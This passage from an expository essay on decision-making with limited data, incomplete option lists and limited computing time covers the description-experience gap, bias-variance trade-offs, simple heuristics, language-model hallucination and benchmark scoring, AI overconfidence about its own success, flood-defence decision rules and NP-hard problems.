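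Small samples also make people too sure of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) in which people recall a few cases and assume these represent the rest. Suppose a landlord remembers five repair bills and expects the next one to fall between the smallest and the largest. If the bills are independent draws from one distribution, the sixth is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so it has a one in three chance of falling outside her range.

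### Described odds and experienced outcomes

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who had to discover them. One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa each faced three problems from a set of six. Half the students read each option's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and clicking a button drew one outcome from its distribution. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

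The table shows how many students in each group chose the option with the higher average pay-off. Where a probability is below 100%, the other outcome was zero.

| Option with the higher average | Alternative | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 (80%) | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 (20%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
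| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 4 (80%) | 28% | 56% |
| Win 32 (10%) | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 (2.5%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 12% |

The choices of students who read the odds and those who learned by sampling differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience gave rare outcomes too little influence. One choice, between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, resembles deciding whether to buy insurance at a fair price. Most students who read the odds took the certain loss, while most who sampled took the gamble.

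The students drew a median of only 15 times per problem across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The students also gave more weight to recent draws. The average pay-offs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is less likely to be among the latest draws, so this habit would reduce its influence even after many draws.

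Hertwig and colleagues suggested that the same difference may lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccination. A parent could read on an official website that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Doctors have access to the same statistic, but few have seen such a case.

Fox and Hadar (2006) gave the main reply in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people give low probabilities too much weight and high ones too little. Fox and Hadar argue that the theory can still describe people who learn by sampling, if we use the frequencies they saw instead of the true ones. Someone who never drew the large loss does not know it exists, so she has not underweighted it. The dispute matters for prevention because better data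 should solve the problem if poor samples are its only cause, but may not if people also discount what they have seen.

A much larger body of evidence supports part of each position. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, far below the original 36. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly vanished when both were risky. Sampling error was the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they had missed at least one possible outcome. But a gap remained in trials where the observed frequencies closely matched the true probabilities.

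The same analysis shows that people often choose sensibly given a misleading sample. Among people who had missed an outcome, a median of 89% of choices went to the option with the better average in their own draws, compared with 66% among people who had seen every outcome. When people chose from described odds, only 55% of choices favoured the option with the higher expected value. Small samples make choosing easier by exaggerating the differences between options. The options' averages differed by about 40% in people's samples but by only 19% in the descriptions, so people may stop sampling early because the choice already looks obvious.

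Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, objected that a sample and a stated probability provide different information even when the numbers match. In their example, a manager can keep a product that earns $2 million or launch one that would earn either $12 million or nothing. She has seen one such launch succeed and four fail. If the true success rate is 20%, launching earns $2.4 million on average, which is more than keeping the product. But if she had no view about the rate before seeing these five cases, she should still assign a 26% chance to the rate being below the break-even point of 16.7%. Some caution that looks like underweighting may therefore be justified.

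To separate the two effects, Klingebiel and Zhu added a group who read a record of someone else's draws. People gave rare outcomes less weight when they read the record than when they read a probability, and even less when they drew the sample themselves. Those who chose from samples also picked the option with the higher expected pay-off more often. An analyst forecasting how many households will buy flood cover should therefore find out whether the households have read the odds of a flood or know the risk only from living by the river, and should not assume that those who read the odds will choose better.

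### Bias, variance and noise

An analyst with a small sample faces the same difficulty as the households, and must decide how far to trust it. Statisticians study this choice by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the true average outcome and a method's average prediction across many possible samples. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in the outcome itself, which no method can predict.

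Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the yearly chance of fire for a house on a particular street. The true chance is 2%, while the city average is 1%. She can use the street's own record, which is right on average but varies widely by chance, or the city average, which is based on so many houses that it hardly varies but is always one percentage point too low. The table gives the squared errors, in squared percentage points, when she predicts whether a particular house on the street will burn. A house-year is one house observed for one year.

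| Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street's record, 50 house-years | 0 | 3.92 | 196 | 199.92 |
| City average | 1 | 0 | 196 | 197.00 |
| Street's record, 1,000 house-years | 0 | 0.20 | 196 | 196.20 |

The insurer does better to ignore the street's record until it covers 196 house-years, even though that record is the only evidence about the street. Noise is much larger than the other two parts of the error because nobody can predict which house will burn, but it does not affect which estimate is better.

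The formula applies only to squared error, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it does not hold when all mistakes count equally. Suppose the fire service gives free alarms to streets where the risk is above 1.5%. The city average leads to the wrong decision about this street every time. The record of 50 house-years has the larger squared error, but it leads to the right decision whenever it contains at least one fire, which happens 64% of the time. Bias can also do harm that squared error does not show. For example, an insurer who always charges too little loses money year after year.

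### When simple rules beat fuller models

The same trade-off explains how a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information, can predict better than a method that uses all of it. Suppose a safety inspector must say which of two chemical plants is more likely to have an accident. She knows whether each has had one in the past five years, whether it is over thirty years old, and whether outside contractors maintain it. She could use one of these methods:

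- Take-the-best checks the clues in order of how reliably each has predicted accidents, and decides by the first on which the plants differ. If plant A has had an accident and plant B has not, the inspector picks A and stops.
- Tallying, or equal weighting, counts the warning signs. If plant B is old and relies on contractors while A does neither, B has two signs to A's one, so she picks B.
- Multiple regression calculates from past cases how much weight each clue should have, and then adds up the weighted clues.

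In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared regression, take-the-best and equal weighting on 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as city populations and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half the cases and tested it on the other half. Regression was best on the cases used for fitting, with 77% correct, against 75% for take-the-best and 73% for equal weighting. On the new cases it fell to 68%, while take-the-best scored 71% and equal weighting 69%. Regression had adjusted its weights to chance patterns in the first half that did not recur in the second. On average, take-the-best looked up only 2.4 of the 7.7 available clues.

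Investors face a harder version of this problem. To calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, an investor needs each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with the return of every other asset. That means estimating 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Splitting the money equally between the assets requires no estimates. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data, and none was consistently better than an equal split on new data. They calculated that, for assets resembling American shares, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform an equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Markets are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

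The simple rule's advantage shrinks as data accumulate, because variance falls while the rule's bias stays. The advantage also depends on whether the bias suits the problem. Equal shares work badly when the list of options is lopsided. For example, an investor who splits her money equally between nine banks and one government bond has 90% of it in banks. Take-the-best works best when the top clue outweighs all the later ones combined, and learning the order of the clues also takes data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early contests left out standard machine-learning methods, which Chater, Oaksford and colleagues later found to perform just as well as take-the-best.

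These results are consistent with expected utility theory, in which free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average. The theory assumes that she weighs new information against what she already believes, whereas ordinary regression uses only the sample. If the insurer knows that streets typically differ from the city average by about one percentage point, she should give the street's record of 50 house-years a weight of roughly 20% and the city average roughly 80%. Her typical error in estimating the street's risk is then about 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the city average alone and 2.0 for the street's record alone. The performance of the simple rules shows that more calculation does not make up for missing data, but not that ignoring information is better than weighing it correctly. However, an insurer who has no idea how much streets differ may not be able to weigh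 it correctly.

### False answers from facts seen once

A language model's training text contains very little data about many particular facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. They can be costly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases.

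Kalai and colleagues explain part of the problem with Alan Turing's idea that the things seen only once in a sample indicate how much the sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%.

Birthdays are a similar case. Training text mentions Einstein's birthday many times, some people's once, perhaps in an obituary, and many people's not at all. No pattern links a person to a date, so learning a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict the next. If it gives a date for someone whose birthday was not in the text, the date is almost certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

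The exact bound is slightly lower. Let s be the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, N the number of examples, and E the number of possible wrong answers to a question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and s = 20%, the bound comes to about 18% minus δ.

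The result rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, with each correct answer drawn at random and independently of the others. A model can do better where there is a pattern to learn.
- The questions resemble those in the training text, and that text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse, since real text repeats many falsehoods.
- The model is a base model, which has learned to imitate text but has had no further training in how to answer.
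- The model is calibrated, meaning that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero.

A model can avoid these errors if it does not meet the last assumption. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense because it would decline to answer far more often than the writers of its training text. Missing data therefore explain why a model cannot give the right answer, but not why, even after further training, it still gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know".

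### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

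Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If the penalty is t/(1 − t), a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering and zero from declining. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

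Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lowers it to −44 if each wrong answer loses 3 points, because on average 36 of the 40 guesses are wrong.

Rational choice theory is useful here because it predicts the guessing from the scoring rule alone. Friedman's "as if" defence fits this case well because developers train models for high test scores, which serves as practice, and release the best performers, which serves as selection. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much guessing would fall if the tests changed. Letting a model search the web can supply missing facts, but the scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

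Some tests have begun to change how they score wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gives accuracy on factual questions a weight of 10% in its main index and avoiding false answers a weight of 5%. In a separate index of models that choose between set answers, the firm now scores confidence as well as correctness, so a wrong answer given with high confidence lowers the score more than one given with low confidence.

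### How often models guess

The firm's factual test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is calculated from the questions a model doesn't get right, as the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The figures below come from the firm's publications between October and December 2026, except the one for Claude Fable 5.2, which is calculated from its published scores. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

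| Model | Developer | Effort | Share of missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Maximum | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Every model lacks some facts, so the wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without supplying the missing data. More reasoning does not necessarily help, since Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers more often at its higher reasoning setting. The measure is imperfect because it also counts falsehoods that a model learned from its training text and confidently repeats.

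A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the newest version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly one in eight of those it answers fully. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when it launched the test in November 2025, and it has since removed questions that had become too easy.

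The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user for whom a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good. For someone checking drug doses, a mistake might do nine times as much harm. At that penalty, Fable 5.2's results would be worth 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A model that knew only half the answers and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would get 50 − 9 × 2 = 32, although its ordinary net score would be 48, compared with Fable 5.2's 67. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

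## How missing knowledge of options and outcomes produces error

Suppose a town has measured its river for 500 years, so its engineer can estimate the chance of a flood closely. She is considering a wall along the bank. Rain that now drains into the river might then collect on the town's side of the wall and flood the streets. She cannot learn this from the river record, because the town has never had a wall. More measurements would improve her probability estimates for the outcomes she has considered, but would not help her identify the one she has missed.

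She may also overlook an option, such as paying farmers upstream to let their meadows flood, or a causal link, such as the way walls block drainage. She cannot discover the gap by calculating expected utility, because the formula adds up only the outcomes she lists and gives an unlisted outcome no more weight than an impossible one. Simon's complaint about "unanticipated consequences" was about this gap. In a 1983 passage quoted at the start of Spender's chapter (*Simon and Knight*, 2024), Simon wrote that reasoning must start from values and facts it is given, and that logic cannot justify those starting points.

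### Small and large worlds

Savage, who extended expected utility to personal probabilities, thought his theory applied only in what he called a small world. There, the decision-maker can consider every way the world might turn out and settle in advance what she would do in each case. In a large world, she will face situations that she could not have examined beforehand. Savage's theory formalizes the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess on the "look before you leap" principle.

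A chess player lacks only the computing time to find the best move, but someone planning a picnic couldn't list everything that might spoil it, even with a faster computer.

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) explains why Savage limited his theory to situations where a person can foresee what she might learn. Savage's axioms require consistency, not accuracy, and he valued consistency because it gave a person a way to test her gut feelings. She asks herself what she would believe if she learned one thing or another, and if the answers clash, she revises them until they fit. She can't do this for things she can't foresee. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory elsewhere. Binmore compares this to applying flat geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, but those of a triangle from the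 North Pole to two points on the equator add up to more.

Knight's "uncertainty" covers both an engineer who can list the outcomes but not estimate their probabilities and one whose list is incomplete. Spender counts ignorance, indeterminacy, incommensurability and irrelevance as separate problems that managers have to handle by judgment, and he dismisses as trivial the idea that uncertainty is just a lack of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Knight and the economist John Maynard Keynes also thought a person may reasonably be unable to compare two options. The ordering axiom, by contrast, requires her to rank them or be indifferent.

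### A flood defence under four rules

Decision theorists have rules for someone who knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Suppose the engineer can build a low bank, a high wall or nothing. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, including building costs. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result any listed option would have given in the same circumstances.

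| Defence | No flood | Flood | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −10 | −10 | 7 |
| Low bank | −1 | −5 | −5 | 2 |
| High wall | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

- **Expected value.** If p is the probability of a flood, the three expected results are −10p, −1 − 4p and −3. She should build nothing if p is below 1/6, the bank if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the wall if it is higher.
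- **Maximin.** She chooses the option with the best worst result, which is the wall. She needs no probability.
- **Minimax regret.** She chooses the option with the smallest largest regret, which is the bank. If no flood comes, she has wasted 1 million, and if one comes, she is 2 million worse off than with the wall.
- **Satisficing.** If she accepts any loss up to 5 million, both the bank and the wall pass, and she builds whichever she examines first.

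These rules can lead to different defences from the same table, and none of them is best in every case. If she uses maximin, she ignores how much protection costs in ordinary years. Even if a flood cost 3.1 million with the bank, she would still build the wall, which would cost 2 million more without a flood and save only 0.1 million in one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount that Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. They also quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson as writing that situations with a best decision rule "are rare and uninteresting".

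### An outcome nobody listed

Now suppose a cloudburst may hit the town when the river isn't flooding. Without a defence, the water drains away and does 2 million of damage. Behind the low bank, it collects before spilling over, and the total loss, including the cost of the bank, is 4 million. Behind the high wall, it rises much further, and the total loss is 12 million.

The next table shows how listing the cloudburst changes the engineer's choice. To calculate expected value, she starts with a 60% chance of a flood and a 40% chance of no flood, then realises that half of that 40% is the chance of a cloudburst.

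| Rule | Choice without the cloudburst | Choice with the cloudburst |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wall | Bank |
| Maximin | Wall | Bank |
| Minimax regret | Bank | Bank |
| Satisficing, losses up to 5 | Bank or wall | Bank |

If she maximises expected value without listing the cloudburst, she chooses the wall because she expects to lose 3 million with it. The true average loss is 4.8 million, compared with 4 million for the bank. Knowing the exact chance of a flood would only make her more confident in the wrong choice. Maximin, the most cautious rule, also leads her to the wall, because she believes she can lose at most 3 million with it. She could lose 12 million, the worst possible result of any defence. Simon listed maximin among the classical procedures, and like expected value, it depends on a complete list of outcomes.

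Minimax regret gives the right answer here by luck. If the trapped water had broken the bank and cost 12 million there too, the rule would have led her to the wrong defence. A satisficer would also have to be lucky and examine the bank first, because one who examines the wall first builds it and stops looking.

A missing option can also be expensive. Suppose the town could pay farmers upstream 2 million to let their meadows take the floodwater, which would protect the town without blocking its drains. The town would lose 2 million with or without a flood and 4 million in a cloudburst. These losses are smaller than the wall's in all three cases, and they average 2.4 million with the probabilities above. Adding the meadows to the original table would also raise the bank's largest regret from 2 to 3, because an option's regret depends on the other options in the table.

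Simon informally tested his students and friends with a problem about a hot-dog stand, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani. When they could not compute the odds, they looked for options like the meadows, which depend less on the uncertain event. This is sensible, since someone who will lose about the same amount either way hardly needs to know the odds. But Simon called the test crude empiricism in a footnote and gave no figures, and nobody could see whether the options they invented would have worked.

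Simon also noted that a person may have to choose an option and experience the result to learn what it leads to. He wrote that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Trying cheese costs little, but an engineer who learns about drainage by building the wall has already spent 3 million.

### Assigning probabilities anyway

Bayesians express all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. They reply that the engineer should assign probabilities even without good data, and they can argue that she cannot avoid acting on some estimate. Given the original table, building the bank maximises expected value only if the chance of a flood is between 1/6 and 1/2, whether or not she states a number. She can allow for surprises by adding "something else" to her list. If 4 out of 20 similar towns met an unforeseen problem after building defences,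 she might give that entry a probability of 20%.

The catch-all still needs a pay-off for every defence. If she assumes that "something else" would have the same pay-off whatever she builds, it cancels out of the comparison and she still chooses the wall. It can change her choice only if she has some idea which defence would be worst affected by a surprise. She may have learned this from experience, for example if unexpected problems have been worse with large structures than with small ones.

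Without a catch-all, evidence cannot correct the omission. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of an outcome E after data D as

P(E | D) = P(D | E) × P(E) / P(D)

If P(E) is zero at the start, it stays at zero whatever the data. To consider a new outcome, the engineer has to change her list, and Bayes' rule provides no method for doing that. Dominitz and Manski point out that adding an outcome must lower the probability of some old ones, since the total has to remain 1. To give the new outcome 20%, she could reduce all the old probabilities in proportion, which lowers the chance of a flood from 60% to 48%, or leave the flood at 60% and take the whole 20% from "no flood". She has to use her understanding of rain and rivers to decide.

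Binmore adds that such a discovery may reasonably reverse a person's view of which of two outcomes she already knew about is more likely, because she had not thought them through before. He would keep Bayesian methods, which he considers arguably as good as any other modelling tool or better, and rejects only the claim that they are the one rational way to decide in every situation. The flood example supports this modest view, since maximin and minimax regret also fail when the list is incomplete, so refusing to state probabilities would not protect the engineer from the cloudburst.

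### Questions that more of the same data cannot answer

Econometricians call a difficulty that does not shrink as the sample grows an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski illustrate it with an American election poll of May 2024, in which 54.4% of those who responded supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. If a share r responds and a share m of them supports a candidate, then true support may lie anywhere between

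m × r and m × r + (1 − r)

In this poll, his support could be as low as 0.7% if nobody who stayed silent supports him, or as high as 99.4% if they all do. If the pollster calls ten times as many people and the same share responds, the range stays the same.

Pollsters usually get a single figure by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, after adjusting for traits such as age. A weaker assumption, that support among nonrespondents is within 5 points of support among respondents, puts the true figure between about 49.5% and 59.3%. But pollsters need evidence from outside the poll, such as follow-up interviews, to justify the 5-point limit. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

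The engineer faces the same kind of problem, because nobody can observe the same town both with and without a wall. Records from walled towns would help her more than a longer river record, if she has reason to think those towns have similar drains and rainfall to hers.

Dominitz and Manski apply this to the hope that artificial superintelligence will solve such problems. More computing power can help find the best option under each rule, but it does not reveal what the silent voters think or settle whether to use expected value, maximin or minimax regret. They associate intelligence with drawing up a realistic list of possibilities, without excluding any on unsupported assumptions or including any that good evidence rules out. They see no sign that current machine-learning systems will become better than people at this. Published methods mostly fill gaps with invented values, on the assumption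 that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Dominitz and Manski found no machine-learning work that gave a range of possible values instead.

Dominitz and Manski's logical point applies to any reasoner, however capable, because the poll is compatible with every figure in the range. Their forecast about AI is less secure because it rests on how researchers program machines to fill gaps in data, rather than on a comparison of the considerations that people and AI systems identify when they face a decision. A language model trained on text about hundreds of flood walls might well mention drainage to an engineer who had overlooked it. Dominitz and Manski allow that some future form of AI may find an approach that people cannot now imagine.

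### Cases unlike the training data

An AI system can fail the same way the engineer did when its training data leave out a kind of case. Suppose a model learns to predict flood damage from records of 500 past floods, none of which did any damage because they were all lower than the town's new wall. The model will probably predict no damage from a flood that rises over the wall. Training it on another 5,000 low floods would make it more confident in that prediction, but the prediction would be no more accurate.

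Weather researchers have tested how AI models handle extreme events missing from their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. The model could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class. The developers of StormGen, a system that generates rainstorms, got a better result. They withheld 96 of the most extreme storm records from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and report that the generated storms agreed with the withheld ones. But they also told StormGen to produce a storm of an extreme type, and a forecaster who does not know that such a storm is coming would not know to give that instruction.

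Models trained on some extreme events can predict such events very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre. The AI model FGN predicted the storm's position better for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately. One likely reason is that the main historical record used for training understates cyclone winds. The developers had later trained FGN on more accurate data, but the winds it predicted still resembled those in the older record. An emergency planner using such a model could therefore prepare in the right place but for too weak a storm.

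### Models' forecasts of their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could predict whether they would fail at a task. They first showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked for its chance of solving each one, warning that a failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

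In another experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row. They earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed on half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate and roughly broke even.

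Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the choices were rational given the models' own forecasts. For each level of earnings, they found the cut-off c that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. At the cut-off, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility u for earnings w must satisfy

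c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far has a cut-off of 70%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −2.33, so losing a dollar affects the model's choices 2.33 times as much as winning one. Utilities calculated this way rose with earnings for every model, and all were risk-averse. The models' choices were therefore close to maximising expected utility, but the probabilities they used were too high. With a cut-off of 70%, a model that estimates its chance of success at 80% accepts a contract that it would decline if it used the true chance of 50%.

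This test of rationality is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers fitted the utilities to the same choices they were trying to explain. Each model also stated its forecast and its decision in a single reply, so it may have made the decision match the forecast. The result is still useful to a risk analyst because it suggests that correcting a model's forecasts would improve its choices without changing how it chooses.

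The models could not reason before answering in these two experiments. In a third experiment, they worked through 499 software repairs, taking up to 70 steps on each, and updated their forecasts along the way. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Later models have the same weakness. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge finished solutions to 100 harder software tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then try to settle them. Of these, 87 were suitable for the analysis.

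| Model | Task | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Settling nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement. The forecasts were still useful for ranking, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance but only 5 of the other 70. The way it selected the problems may make it look more overconfident than it is. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems it rates above 50% will include many it has overrated and leave out those it has underrated.

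Asking a model to look for faults can improve its forecasts. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to search for bugs before judging a solution, the average gap between stated confidence and success fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about both good and bad solutions, so an operator could have narrowed its gap as much by lowering all its forecasts.

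Greater general ability does not seem to give models the self-knowledge they lack. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that leading models did not describe their own behaviour detectably better than small models did. The leading models' predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that they know how AI systems tend to behave but not how they themselves differ.

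A model can gain some of this missing knowledge from a record of its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household tasks and rewarded it for forecasts that matched how its attempts ended. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to below 12. The model learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

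## How too little computing time produces error

A decision-maker with good data and a complete list of options may still lack the time to work out which option is best. Suppose the safety manager of a chemical plant has 60 possible safeguards, such as extra valves, alarms and drills, and can use any combination of them. That gives 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations. A computer that evaluated a billion of them a second would need about 36 years to check them all. Each additional safeguard doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more safeguards in the same time.

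If the manager has only an hour, her plan depends on the order in which the computer checks the combinations. Suppose it checks those of the first two safeguards on her list, then adds the third, then the fourth, and so on. It gets through every combination of the first 41 and some that include the 42nd, but none that include any of the last 18. If the best safeguard is number 50, her plan leaves it out. She would make the same mistake each time she repeated the calculation, so the shortage of time produces bias as well as random error.

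### When brute force is unnecessary

A problem with many combinations can still be easy. If each safeguard prevents a fixed loss regardless of the others, and the manager has no spending limit, she can judge each one separately, which takes only 60 comparisons.

With a fixed budget she has to weigh the safeguards against each other, but she can still avoid checking every combination. She splits the list into two halves of 30, each with about a billion combinations. The computer sorts the combinations of one half by cost. Then, for each combination of the other half, it looks up the best combination from the sorted half that the remaining money can buy. This takes minutes instead of 36 years. With 120 safeguards, however, each half would have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and the search would again take decades.

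*An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (2026) describes similar shortcuts for other problems, such as packing items into bins. It reports that these better algorithms have weakened, and in some cases disproved, the old belief that no method is faster than brute force.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. The manager's budget problem is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody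 has proved it.

NP-hardness describes how fast the work grows in the worst cases as a problem gets larger, so a particular case of an NP-hard problem may still be easy. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, for example, but mathematicians have solved some very large cases of it.

Satisficing does not always avoid the difficulty. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions that each involve up to three of the choices, such as "install a second valve, or fit an alarm, or store no solvent here". It is NP-hard, and a satisficer with several minimum standards faces the same kind of problem. Lower standards save time if they make acceptable options common. If one combination in a thousand is good enough, the manager can expect to find one after about a thousand random tries. If only one of the 10¹⁸ is good enough, checking them one by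 one will take about 18 years on average.

### Near-best answers

In the budget problem, finding a plan close to the best takes little computing time. The manager rounds the benefit of each safeguard to a coarser unit, so that many combinations have the same total benefit, and the computer keeps only the cheapest combination for each total. With 60 safeguards, about 20 million steps guarantee a plan within 1% of the best.

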